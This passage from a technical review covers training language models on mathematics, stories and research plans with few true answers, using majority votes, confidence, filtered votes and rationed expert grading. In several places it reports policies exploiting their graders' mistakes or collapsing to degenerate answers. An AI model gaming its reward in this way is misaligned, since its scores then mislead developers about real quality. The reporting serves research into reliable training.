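He and colleagues suggest that larger models reach a degenerate solution sooner because they have more capacity to fit false rewards. The results go against the idea that stronger models need less outside grading if strength means size, but support it if strength means suitable earlier training, though that training may have used a good deal of outside help. The evidence on size comes from only two pairs of models, and a model that takes longer to degenerate does not necessarily end up better. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on majority votes for DAPO problems, the 8B model scored higher on all four mathematics tests.

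### When the model can check its own arithmetic

He and colleagues also tried a reward that does not depend on agreement, using Countdown, the number puzzle described earlier. The model wrote an expression, then checked whether the expression used each given number exactly once and reached the target. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles.

Around step 200, reward accuracy dropped as the policy began to exploit the checker's mistakes. It then recovered and settled above 50%, while the policy's true accuracy kept rising. Both models did much better with the checker's reward than with a reward for confidence. Skill at following instructions also mattered. The chat-trained version of Qwen3-1.7B improved from above 60% accuracy to above 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the base version learned with only one of them.

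Self-checking worked here partly because each puzzle states the target its solution must reach, whereas a competition problem does not state its answer. The detailed checking instructions also served partly as a rubric. Rentschler and Roberts's grader had the harder task of judging solutions to word problems, and their policy learned to exploit it.

### Which models can learn from weak signals

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained them on mathematics, science and puzzles about graphs (networks of points and lines), and weakened the grading in three ways:

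- They used true answers, but for only eight problems.
- They replaced up to 90% of the true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer.
- They used no answers, and rewarded either majority votes or confidence.

In the first setting, they recorded the step at which the training reward levelled off. The table gives the results for mathematics.

| Model | Step at which the reward levelled off | Gain on MATH-500 by then (points) |
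|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 |

The Llama models learned to answer their eight training problems fastest but improved least on new ones. Wrong labels also hurt them more. Nearly all the models did well with 30% of the labels wrong. In mathematics and science, the Qwen models still improved with 70% wrong, but the Llama models got worse at 50%. The Qwen models also got worse at 50% on the graph puzzles.

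The models did worse when trained without any labels. Majority voting produced lasting gains only in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Qwen2.5-3B improved in science at first but collapsed after 500 steps. Rewarding confidence led to collapse in every setting.

A model can learn from labels that are mostly wrong but not from its own votes. One difference is that a wrong label stays the same during training, whereas the vote changes to match the policy's most common answer. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, tested this by adding errors to the rewards in an arithmetic task. At the same error rate, errors that followed the policy's own predictions did much more harm than errors that did not.

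Llama's solutions were more varied than Qwen's, although Rahman and colleagues had expected the failing models to write less varied solutions. In mathematics, the models differed most clearly in *faithfulness*, which is whether the written reasoning supports the final answer. A language model that judged the solutions rated many of Llama's correct answers as unsupported by their reasoning. The researchers take this as a sign that Llama was memorising answers. In science, nearly all the models' reasoning was faithful, and the models that generalised best had the most varied faithful solutions.

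To test whether preparation could help, they trained two copies of the base Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 example solutions, one with the full reasoning and the other with only the final write-up. They did the same with a version that had already been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then trained all four copies under each kind of weak grading: eight problems, 70% wrong labels, and majority votes.

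Only the copies that had seen full reasoning improved substantially with eight problems or with majority votes. The copy that had also read the mathematical text did best in all three settings. Reading the text without seeing full reasoning produced modest gains with wrong labels and negligible gains in the other two settings. Full reasoning examples also made the model's later solutions more faithful. This supports the researchers' explanation but does not prove it, because the examples may also have taught other useful habits.

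This preparation depended on external grading. Rahman and colleagues kept only reasoning examples with correct final answers, so 43,500 solutions had been checked before the label-free training began, more than 40 times the 1,024 problems in their original majority-vote runs. They also used true answers to remove training problems that a model always or never solved, even for the runs that then trained without labels. The preparation may still be worthwhile if the model later trains on many more problems, but it moves the external grading earlier instead of eliminating it.

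### Taking the vote from another source

Two groups have tried to prevent the collapse without adding labels. Zhang and colleagues tested three ways to grade the policy's solutions without a vote among those same solutions.

In the first version, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rephrases each problem. The policy solves both wordings, and the vote on each one supplies the label for the other. In the second, the votes come from a slowly changing copy of the policy. After each step, the copy's parameters move 1% of the way towards the policy's, and this share shrinks to 0.01% by the end of training. If the policy suddenly starts answering 0 to everything, the copy's votes will not reward those answers until the copy gives them too. The third version combines the first two.

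The rewording version stayed stable on MATH's 7,500 problems but collapsed on about 14,000 problems from DAPO. It also depends on a capable outside model to reword the problems. Qwen3-1.7B produced usable versions of only 27% of the MATH problems. The slow copy stayed stable on both sets. Its votes became more accurate as it learned from the policy, whereas a frozen copy's votes hardly improved.

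The table shows average accuracy on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024 after training on the DAPO problems, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' results.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Slow copy | Slow copy and rewording | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.8 | 23.1 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 32.3 | 41.1 | 46.9 | 47.8 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.4 | 46.6 | 50.4 | 51.0 | 57.6 |

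The combined version achieved 81% of the gain from true answers for Llama, 77% for Qwen3-4B and 74% for Qwen3-8B. These differences are small, but they don't suggest that stronger models need true answers less. Llama's gain from plain majority voting seems to conflict with Rahman and colleagues' results for the same model, possibly because of the choice of checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues' majority-vote score for Qwen3-4B comes from before its collapse, and the same may be true of Llama.

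On GSM8K, the school word problems from the previous section, training with the slow copy brought Qwen3-8B to 94.0%, compared with 87.2% when training with true answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these problems are easy enough that the model doesn't need labels to bring out what it already knows. On the harder competition tests, both Qwen models scored clearly higher when trained with true answers.

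It is also unclear whether the slow copy prevents collapse or only delays it. Zhang and colleagues show results for about 300 steps of 128 problems each, or roughly 38,000 problems, while the most stable run by He and colleagues collapsed after about 64,000.

### Pooling the votes of several models

Tan and colleagues train two or more copies of a model on different parts of the problem set and pool their votes. The copies start out identical but soon make different mistakes, so one copy's confident error is less likely to win. Their method, RLER, also gives partial credit when the vote is close. If 9 of 16 solutions reach one answer and 5 reach another, ordinary voting gives the first answer a reward of 1 and the second 0, whereas RLER would give them roughly 0.8 and 0.14. RLER also trains on fewer of the winning solutions when the winner is in doubt. Finally, the researchers merge the copies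 into one model.

They tested this on competition mathematics and on newly generated arithmetic problems.

| Model and task | Before training | Majority vote | RLER | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, competition problems | 25.7 | 33.0 | 37.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, competition problems | 13.5 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, arithmetic | 41.5 | 57.4 | 71.5 | 93.2 |
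| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, arithmetic | 30.7 | 48.4 | 63.9 | 70.2 |

In the first row, RLER came within 1.4 points of training on true answers. Zhang and colleagues' method reached 35.3 in the same comparison, while training on the model's own written judgements cut its score to 13.4. But this is a favourable case, because Qwen2.5-Math was the only model family with lasting gains from majority votes in Rahman and colleagues' study. Tan and colleagues also warn that popular benchmark problems may have appeared in models' earlier training, so they generated new arithmetic problems. On those problems, RLER left Qwen2.5-1.5B almost 22 points behind training on true answers, even with four copies.

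RLER kept improving as the training set grew from 8,000 problems to about a million, whereas He and colleagues' single models had collapsed on large sets. The main drawback is memory use, which roughly doubles with two copies.

Tan and colleagues also measured how much damage wrong majority votes do. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on arithmetic with ordinary majority voting, but used the true answers to correct some of the rewards given to wrong solutions.

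| Share of false rewards corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 57.6% |
| 10% | 66.6% |
| 30% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 83.1% |
| 100% | 96.0% |

When they instead corrected every case where the vote had rejected a right answer, accuracy reached only 74.8%. As in Rad and colleagues' programming experiment, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones.

The first tenth of the corrections added 9 points, more than the later tenths did on average. A developer cannot identify the false rewards without knowing the answers, but checking a random tenth of all the rewards would catch about a tenth of the false ones. So on this task, a small amount of external grading would probably have recovered a good part of what majority voting lost.

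## Competition mathematics with a small share of answers given

Correcting even a tenth of the false rewards helped Tan and colleagues' model, so a developer might supply true answers for a small share of the problems and use the model's votes for the rest, which is called *semi-supervised* training. In several experiments this did nearly as well as training on every answer, and in two groups of results it did slightly better. However, training on the few labelled problems alone produced most of the improvement. Adding votes on unlabelled problems helped only when the developer had a way to tell which votes to trust.

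### Why a few true answers might help with the rest

The labelled problems can affect the unlabelled ones because one policy trains on both at once. A method that solves one equation often works on another. True answers also discourage bad habits, such as the collapsed model's habit of answering 0 to everything. Answering 0 can win the vote on unlabelled problems, but it gets no reward on a labelled problem whose answer is 12. As long as some of the model's solutions still reach 12, GRPO reinforces those and discourages the zeros. Once every solution ends in 0, they all get the same score and the true answer has no effect, so the labels have to discourage the habit before it takes over.

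In practice, this restraint is weak. In *TRAPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 labelled problems, and it averaged 39.4 on six mathematics tests. When they added 3,000 unlabelled problems and trained on the votes, the average was 39.2. Rewarding confidence instead of votes gave averages of 39.7 to 40.0.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with newer models in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. (This group, at the Chinese company Meituan, is not the one that developed the consistency term for Llama.) They used the true answers for a random 20% of problems and votes for the rest. Training still collapsed, and the best scores before the collapse were no better overall than with votes alone.

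Surprisingly, giving 20% of the answers failed here, though 1% was almost enough in school arithmetic. One likely reason is that the arithmetic grader's log-probability reward could give a labelled problem far more weight than an unlabelled one, whereas here the two count about equally. The competition problems are also harder, so more of the votes are wrong.

### How TraPO decides which votes to trust

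Yang and colleagues use the labelled problems as a guide to the unlabelled ones. Their method, TraPO, follows how the model's performance on each problem changes during training. It trusts the vote on an unlabelled problem if the model seems to be learning that problem in the same way as the labelled ones. The steps are:

1. In each pass through the data, the policy writes eight solutions to every problem.
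2. For a labelled problem, TraPO records the share of solutions that are correct. For an unlabelled one, it records the share that agree with the majority.
3. During a warm-up of several passes, the policy trains only on the labelled problems, but TraPO keeps recording the shares for all of them.
4. TraPO averages the records of the labelled problems and measures how closely each unlabelled problem's record resembles this average.
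5. The policy then trains on the labelled problems and on those unlabelled problems that are in the most similar 10% or above a fixed threshold. The records of the selected problems join the average.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two records, treated as vectors:

$$\text{similarity}(u, v) = \frac{\sum_j u_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}}$$

Suppose that the average share on labelled problems rises over four passes from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Three unlabelled problems might compare with it as follows:

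| Agreement with the majority over four passes | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0.125, 0.25, 0.375, 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 0.5, 0.375, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.67 |

The score depends only on the shape of the record, so the first problem gets a perfect score even though its agreement is always below the average for labelled problems. The second problem might be one where the model favoured the same answer from the start, right or wrong, and training on labelled problems did not change that.

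The filter selects more accurate votes. Votes were right more than 40 percentage points more often on the 10% of problems with the most similar records than on the 10% with the least similar. When the researchers used 30% of the 3,000 unlabelled problems, the model scored 41.8 with TraPO's selection, 39.7 with a random selection, and 40.2 or 40.5 with selections based on confidence. Using 70% of the problems lowered TraPO's score to 39.8, hardly better than using none.

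Yang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. With high probability, they say, the policy's error is at most

$$R + \lambda + \alpha(1 - S) + L(1 - C + \varepsilon)$$

where $R$ is its error on labelled problems, $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ are constants that reflect how different the two sets of problems are, $S$ is the average similarity, $L$ is a constant for the range of possible answers, $C$ is the average share of votes for the winning answer, and $\varepsilon$ allows for the small number of votes. The formula favours unlabelled problems that the model learns like labelled ones. But it also gives a lower limit on the error when the votes are more unanimous, even if they are unanimously wrong. The argument also assumes that correct solutions to similar problems change the model in similar directions, which is most of what needed explaining.

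### What "10% of the labels" means

The main TraPO experiments used problems from a collection of 45,000. The table shows average scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the six mathematics tests and on three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Training problems | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| 45,000 with votes | 38.2 | 52.4 |
| 1,000 with true answers | 39.4 | 52.1 |
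| 1,000 with true answers, 3,000 with votes, no filter | 39.2 | 50.2 |
| 1,000 with true answers, 3,000 through TraPO | 42.6 | 56.1 |
| 4,000 with true answers | 43.1 | 56.7 |
| 4,000 with true answers, 12,000 through TraPO | 45.6 | 59.7 |
| 45,000 with true answers | 45.5 | 57.3 |

The claim that TraPO needs only 10% of the labels is based on comparing the last two rows. The TraPO run used 4,000 true answers, about 9% of the 45,000 used in the fully supervised run. But the TraPO run used only 16,000 problems in all, so a quarter of them had true answers. The paper also says that this run beat full supervision on every test, but by its own figures the run was behind on AIME 2024 (24.3 to 25.1) and AMC (60.0 to 62.0), and tied on a third test.

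The 4,000 true answers alone raised the mathematics score by 24.1 points, most of the 26.5-point gain from using all 45,000. Adding 12,000 filtered problems raised it another 2.5 points, about as much as adding the other 41,000 true answers. Some of the initial gain probably came from learning to present answers properly, since before training the model scored 18.2% on a four-option multiple-choice science test, below the 25% expected from guessing.

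The comparison with 45,000 labels may also make TraPO look better than it is, because the full-label score comes from another group's paper and the runs on smaller sets made more passes through their data. Judging by the reported computing time, the model trained about five times as long per problem on a set of 4,000 as on the set of 45,000. Yang and colleagues themselves cite evidence that many passes through a small, well-chosen set can work better than a few passes through a large one.

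A fairer test gives both methods the same problems, and full supervision usually scored higher in such tests. It led TraPO by 0.5 points on 4,000 problems from the main collection and by 1.2 points on 8,000 from another, with TraPO given a quarter of the answers each time. Nobody trained the model on true answers to all 16,000 problems. If the pattern held, doing so would have beaten TraPO's score of 45.6, and fewer labels would no longer have seemed better.

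TraPO still reduces the number of labels needed. Its experiments varied the number of problems and the labelled share. Among the runs with 500 true answers, the score rose from 39.1 with 500 unlabelled problems to 41.0 with 1,500 and 41.7 with 3,500. The last score is higher than the 39.4 for 1,000 true answers and no unlabelled problems. With 16,000 problems, raising the number of true answers from 2,000 to 4,000 added 1.5 points, but raising it again to 8,000 added only 0.3.

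True answers in one subject also helped the model learn from votes in another. With 1,000 labelled mathematics problems and 1,000 unlabelled questions from other subjects, TraPO scored 41.0 in mathematics and 56.9 in the other subjects. With true answers to all 2,000, it scored 41.9 and 57.8.

These figures don't count the true answers needed for the validation set, which Yang and colleagues used to choose which version of each model to keep.

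### Looking inside the model instead

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoMin*, a follow-up from the same group, found that 81.8% of the votes TraPO selected were right, but that it selected only 12.3% of the right votes available. They blame the similarity rule, because the labelled average rises smoothly while a single problem's record often goes up and down. This may not be the whole explanation, because by the published formula the rule should have selected too many problems. Shares cannot be negative, so even a steadily falling record can have a similarity of 0.67, well above the threshold of 0.4 or 0.5 that the TraPO experiments used.

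GeoMin instead uses the model's internal state to judge votes. Each layer of a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called a vector. GeoMin takes the vector at the end of each solution and scales it to length 1, so only its direction matters. After some training on labelled problems, the vectors for correct solutions tend to point in a different direction from those for incorrect ones.

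GeoMin describes each group by a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell curve for directions. The probability density of a direction $z$ is proportional to $\exp(\kappa\,\mu \cdot z)$, where $\mu$ is the group's average direction and $\kappa$ is larger when the group is more tightly packed. For each solution $k$ to an unlabelled problem, let $\Delta_k$ be how much better it fits the correct group than the incorrect one, added up over the layers that separate the groups best. With $G$ solutions, the problem's score is

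$$s = \frac{1}{G}\left(\sum_{k \in \text{majority}} \Delta_k - \sum_{k \in \text{minority}} \Delta_k\right)$$

Suppose five of eight solutions give the same answer, each with $\Delta = 0.4$, and the other three have $\Delta = -0.2$. The score is (2.0 + 0.6)/8 = 0.325, so the majority answer is probably correct. If the five had $\Delta = -0.3$ and the other three had $\Delta = 0.4$, the score would be about −0.34. A statistical model then divides the problems into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and the policy trains on the high-scoring group.

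This filter was much better. Of the votes it selected, 89.5% were correct, and it found 88.5% of the correct votes available. It depends on external grading because it needs true answers to form the correct and incorrect groups used for comparison. It also takes time to become useful, so the first 100 of the 400 training steps used only labelled problems. Zhu and colleagues say this stage needs to be longer for models whose correct and incorrect solutions are harder to tell apart at the start.

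Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on difficult problems from the DeepMath collection. With true answers to 10% of the problems, it scored 47.9 in mathematics when trained with GeoMin and 43.8 with TraPO. With true answers to all the problems, it scored 46.7.

### How a tenth of the answers could beat all of them

If the answer key is right, a true answer is never worse than a vote on the same problem, so GeoMin's lead over full supervision must come from something other than having fewer labels.

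The two runs also differ in how they weight problems, which partly explains GeoMin's lead. In its first stage, GeoMin triples the weight of problems on which the model's internal state does not clearly separate correct from incorrect solutions, while the fully supervised run used ordinary GRPO. When Zhu and colleagues removed the unlabelled stage but kept the weighting, the score fell by 1.7 points, to about 46.2. So a tenth of the labels, without any votes, came within half a point of full supervision. Most of the labels in the full run seem to have added very little over its 400 steps. A run with all the labels and the same weighting would show how much of the lead comes from the votes, but the paper does not include one.

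Another possibility is that full supervision includes unhelpful problems. The model learns nothing from problems it never solves, even when given true answers. GeoMin mostly selects problems whose votes are right, which the model can already solve some of the time. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that supports this. It dropped 42% of a set of competition problems, mostly ones that Qwen3-4B-Base appeared to have mastered, and gave true answers to 29% of the original set. The model scored 0.3 points higher in mathematics than when trained on the whole set with all the answers.

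The answer key may also contain mistakes. A filter that uses the model's answer when the vote is confident could avoid some of them. *DE-Venus* shows that this can work when errors are common. It replaced between 10% and 90% of the true answers with wrong ones, then let training overrule an answer when the model had settled on a different one. This improved accuracy at every error rate, by as much as 8.8 points when half the answers were wrong. But these errors were planted, and nobody has reported how many of the DeepMath answers are wrong. If very few are, mistakes in the key cannot explain much of a 1.2-point lead.

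Chance is less likely to explain all of GeoMin's lead, because three TraPO runs with the data in different orders had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. Still, the lead is limited to mathematics. On the tests in other subjects, GeoMin scored 69.5, compared with 70.0 for full supervision. *DE-Venus* repeats GeoMin's results but gives the full-supervision score as 69.0, and concludes that GeoMin also won on those tests. The full-supervision scores on the three individual tests average 70.0, so the original figure appears to be right.

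### How much the filter matters

*DE-Venus* puts seven methods into one software framework, which makes them easier to compare. It shares authors with TraPO and GeoMin, so it does not independently confirm their results. The table shows mathematics scores for Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored 29.5 before training.

| Method | No true answers | True answers for 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.7 | 43.2 |
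| Votes from a slowly changing copy | 40.9 | 41.6 |
| Confidence in the whole solution | 40.2 | 40.7 |
| Confidence word by word | 37.2 | 39.2 |
| Self-certainty, another confidence measure | 36.6 | 37.4 |
| TraPO | – | 43.8 |
| GeoMin | – | 47.9 |

Giving the five methods without a filter the true answers to a tenth of the problems raised their scores by 0.5 to 2.0 points. All five still scored below the 46.2 that Zhu and colleagues got from the labelled tenth alone with GeoMin's weighting. In these runs, adding unfiltered votes or confidence rewards seems to have lowered accuracy.

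The same thing happened in a commercial test outside mathematics. The task was to predict which credit limit a loan applicant should get, with 500 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones. *DE-Venus* sets the score from training on the labelled examples alone to 100. Adding unfiltered votes and rewarding confidence each lowered the score to 97, while TraPO raised it to 111 and GeoMin to 114. The paper does not give the underlying accuracy, so it is hard to say how large these gains are in practice.

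### Choosing which problems to label

In the work described so far, the labelled problems were a random sample. Wang and colleagues instead used the training process to select which problems to label. They first confirmed that wrong votes cause the collapse by using the true answers to remove only those votes, which kept training stable. They then asked which wrong votes are most worth correcting.

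Their measure is the difference that a true answer would make to the update. For each problem, they calculate the GRPO advantages of the eight solutions twice, once using the vote and once using the true answer, and take the distance between the two sets:

$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{8} (A_i - \tilde{A}_i)^2}$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of solution $i$ under the true answer and $\tilde{A}_i$ its advantage under the vote. If five of the eight solutions agree, the gap depends on what the other three say:

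| Case | Gap |
|---|---|
| The five are right | 0 |
| The five are wrong and nobody is right | 2.83 |
| The five are wrong and one of the others is right | 4.88 |
| The five are wrong and all three others are right | 5.66 |

In the last case, the true advantages are the exact opposite of the false ones, so training on the vote pushes the model in the wrong direction. When no solution is right, the true answer can only remove this false training signal. The most valuable problems to label are therefore those that the model sometimes solves but usually gets wrong in the same way.

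Wang and colleagues also prove that the larger the gap, the less closely the two updates can align. In the simplest case, where the solutions affect the model's parameters independently and equally, the cosine of the angle between the updates is exactly $1 - \text{gap}^2/16$ for eight solutions. It is 1 when the gap is 0, about −0.49 when the gap is 4.88, and −1 when the gap is 5.66.

Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so the gap can't be used to choose which problems get true answers. The researchers' method, CARE, instead predicts it with two small neural networks, which use the model's internal states, the lengths of the solutions and how the answers are spread. The first network estimates whether the vote is right. The policy trains on the votes that look most reliable (10% of the problems for the smallest model and 25% for the others) and gives less weight to the doubtful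 ones. For the remaining problems, the second network estimates how many of the outvoted solutions are right, and CARE uses this to estimate the gap. The 20% of each batch with the largest expected gaps get true answers, and the policy does not train on the rest. Both networks learn from the true answers obtained so far.

The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests after training on about 17,000 competition problems. The "ideal choice" uses the true gaps to decide which 20% to label, but trains on votes for the rest.

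| Model | Votes only | Random 20% | Ideal choice of 20% | CARE, 20% | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.2 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 32.0 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.5 | 35.5 | 39.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 26.3 | 26.2 | 27.6 | 30.1 | 30.1 |

CARE beat random choice by 2.8 to 8.1 points with the same number of labels, but it also leaves out most of the votes. The ideal choice, which changes only which problems are labelled, gained nothing over random choice for the smallest model and 4 points for the largest. CARE beat the ideal choice with every model even though it had to guess the gaps, so leaving out unreliable votes must account for much of its advantage. Training on randomly chosen labels alone also gave better results than adding votes for the remaining problems.

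The paper uses the random version to represent semi-supervised methods such as TraPO, but this version lacks TraPO's filter. The results therefore do not show that choosing which problems to label works better than filtering votes.

The comparisons all use equal budgets, so they don't show how many random labels would match CARE's 20%. The nearest figure is for the 1.7B model, which matched full supervision when CARE could label 40% of each batch, saving at most 60% of the labels. Training made two passes through the problems, and the budget applies to each batch, so a 20% budget can provide true answers to as many as 40% of the different problems.

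On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, the 1.7B model scored 0.8% before training. It reached 3.6% with votes, 6.4% with a random 20% of the answers, 21.0% with CARE, and 20.9% with all the answers. CARE used no votes here, so its improvement came from the true answers alone. The model could solve so few puzzles that its votes were nearly worthless.

Another option is to label the problems on which the model seems least certain. In the *DE-Venus* experiment that dropped 42% of the problems, the best measure of uncertainty was the number of turning points in the model's reasoning, detected from its attention patterns. Problems can be ranked this way before training starts, whereas CARE selects them batch by batch and needs a source of answers throughout the run.

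### Whether stronger models needed fewer answers

The table lists mathematics results from runs that differ in the share of true answers or the model. The last column gives each run's improvement as a share of the improvement from full supervision.

| Method and model | Problems with true answers | Before | Some answers | All answers | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoMin, Qwen3-8B | 1% | 29.5 | 44.2 | 46.7 | 85% |
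| GeoMin, Qwen3-8B | 5% | 29.5 | 46.9 | 46.7 | 101% |
| GeoMin, Qwen3-8B | 10% | 29.5 | 47.9 | 46.7 | 107% |
| GeoMin, Qwen3-8B | 20% | 29.5 | 48.4 | 46.7 | 110% |
| CARE, Qwen3-1.7B | 20% | 14.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 | 91% |
| CARE, Qwen3-4B | 20% | 14.7 | 37.1 | 41.1 | 85% |
| CARE, Qwen3-8B | 20% | 25.4 | 43.6 | 44.6 | 95% |
| TraPO, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50% | 38.8 | 45.3 | 47.3 | 76% |
| TraPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50% | 19.0 | 41.0 | 41.9 | 96% |
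| TraPO, Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 17.1 | 20.7 | 20.2 | 116% |

In the GeoMin rows, the value of extra labels falls quickly. Majority voting without labels already achieved 77% of the gain for this model. The first 1% of true answers, together with the filter, added 8 percentage points to that, while going from 10% to 20% added only 3.

There is much less evidence on the effect of model strength. The three CARE rows are the cleanest comparison, because the models belong to one family and were trained on the same problems with the same budget. They show no steady trend with model size, since the 8B model came closest to full supervision but the 4B model was further from it than the 1.7B model.

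True answers mattered more for the larger models on these problems. Votes alone achieved 70% of the full gain for the 1.7B model, 66% for the 4B model and 58% for the 8B model. The larger models gained more from votes in absolute terms, but the gain from true answers grew faster with size.

However, CARE could safely use votes on 25% of the problems for the larger models but only 10% for the smallest (1.7B), because the network that predicts whether a vote is right was less accurate for that model. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because the 1.7B model has smaller internal states and trained less stably. A larger model's internal states may therefore better indicate which of its answers to trust, even if the answers still need checking.

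The TraPO rows compare models with very different earlier training, and the unlabelled questions came from outside mathematics. The 1.5B model was the most accurate before training but achieved the smallest share of the gain from full supervision. Llama's 116% means little because full supervision improved that model by only 3 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that labels best guide the use of unlabelled problems in models that learn well from labels, and they advise against relying on TraPO for other models. By that account, TraPO's benefit depends on how well a model learns from true answers, which is not the same as its size or starting accuracy.

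None of these studies trained models of several sizes on several shares of labelled problems, which would be needed to measure whether stronger models need fewer labels. TraPO, GeoMin and CARE each tested a range of shares on only one model, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters.

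## Stories and research plans with rationed expert feedback

Unlike mathematics problems, stories and research plans have no answer key, so an expert has to judge each one. Ye and Benton tested how few expert judgments a model needs if it otherwise relies on its own grades. With its own grades alone, a small model writing stories achieved 8% of the improvement that full expert grading would bring, and a stronger model writing research plans achieved 39%. After the researchers trained the graders on thousands of expert critiques, the models achieved 80% to 100%.

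### Two tasks and a stand-in for the expert

In both experiments, the policy and the grader started as the same model, and a stronger model stood in for the human expert. Measuring what full expert grading can achieve would have been far too expensive with a human expert.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words on suggested topics, 500 for training and 150 for testing. The expert, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote a detailed critique of a story and then scored it from 0 to 100. Its instructions stressed coherence and technique and discouraged clichés.

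In the second, the policy was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It read proposals for research on AI alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), about 300 for training and 60 for testing, and planned the best first experiment for each. The expert was Claude Opus 4.5. On its scale, 50 meant a plan that a median alignment researcher might write, and 100 meant one from a world-class researcher.

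When the expert graded every answer during training, its scores rose by 39 points for stories and 18 points for plans. Further training made the policy's output collapse, so Ye and Benton stopped there and treated the result as the maximum. They rate cheaper methods by the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{score with the cheaper method} - \text{starting score}}{\text{score with full expert grading} - \text{starting score}}$$

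Self-grading used the same grading instructions as the expert. The expert's scores rose at first, then fell within a few hundred steps as the policy began to exploit the self-grader. The 8% for Qwen3-8B is a gain of about 3 points, and the 39% for Haiku is a gain of about 7 points. Even these results needed some expert feedback, because the expert checked the policy every 50 to 100 steps and the researchers kept the last version before the expert's scores fell.

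### Rewriting the grader's instructions

Ye and Benton first tried to improve the grader by changing only its instructions. For the stories, the loop worked as follows:

1. The expert critiques and scores a fresh sample of the policy's stories.
2. A strong model turns ten of these critiques into a rubric. It also sees the grader's own marks for the same stories, so the rubric can target the grader's mistakes.
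3. The strong model writes 20 rubrics in this way, and the researchers keep the three that bring the grader closest to the expert.
4. The policy trains for 50 steps on the grader's scores.
5. The expert scores 100 new stories. If its scores have not dropped markedly, training continues from step 4. Otherwise, the loop returns to step 1.

To compare rubrics in step 3, the researchers measured the correlation between the grader's and the expert's advantages for stories on the same topic. Suppose the expert scores four stories 80, 60, 50 and 50, and the grader scores them 70, 80, 60 and 50. The grader ranks the wrong story first, but the correlation is still about 0.55.

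A positive correlation should be enough for some progress. If each update changes an answer's probability in proportion to its advantage, the expected change in the expert's score is approximately

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{expert}} \cdot A_{\text{grader}}\right]$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the update, $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's score for an answer and $A_{\text{grader}}$ is the advantage that the grader's scores give it. In the example, the average product is about 6.7, so the expert's score should rise.

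In practice, such estimates usually predicted improvement even while the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suggest that quality can collapse suddenly when the policy starts writing incoherent or very long text. Rad and colleagues' threshold for noisy graders has a similar weakness because it also describes only the answers the policy currently writes.

With rubrics, Qwen3-8B recovered up to 35% of the gap, almost all of it before the second set of rubrics. Under the later rubrics, nearly all stories often scored close to full marks, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. Haiku also recovered about 35%, slightly less than with the original instructions.

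Showing the grader a few complete examples of the expert's grading mostly failed, because the policy exploited that grader even faster. The exception was a version for Qwen3-8B with separate examples for each story topic, which also recovered about 35% but needed around 5,000 expert samples.

### How many expert samples each method needed

Ye and Benton mostly report how many times fewer expert samples a run used than full expert grading. The rubric run on stories used about 3,000 expert samples, which they describe as 50 times fewer, so full grading must have used about 150,000. For the research plans, they say only that full grading used on the order of 100,000 samples, so the totals for Haiku below are rough.

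| Source of the grades | Gap recovered, Qwen3-8B | Expert samples | Gap recovered, Haiku 4.5 | Expert samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own model | 8% | checks only | 39% | checks only |
| Own model with rubrics | 35% | 3,000 | 35% | about 3,000 |
| Own model, fine-tuned on critiques | 80% | 7,500 | 100% | about 10,000 |
| The same, with more critiques | 100% | 50,000 | – | – |
| Expert | 100% | 150,000 | 100% | about 100,000 |

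The fine-tuning totals for stories fit the training schedules in the paper. The smallest schedule started with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 at each update, for a total of 7,500 after three updates. The largest started with 20,000 and added 10,000 each time, for a total of 50,000.

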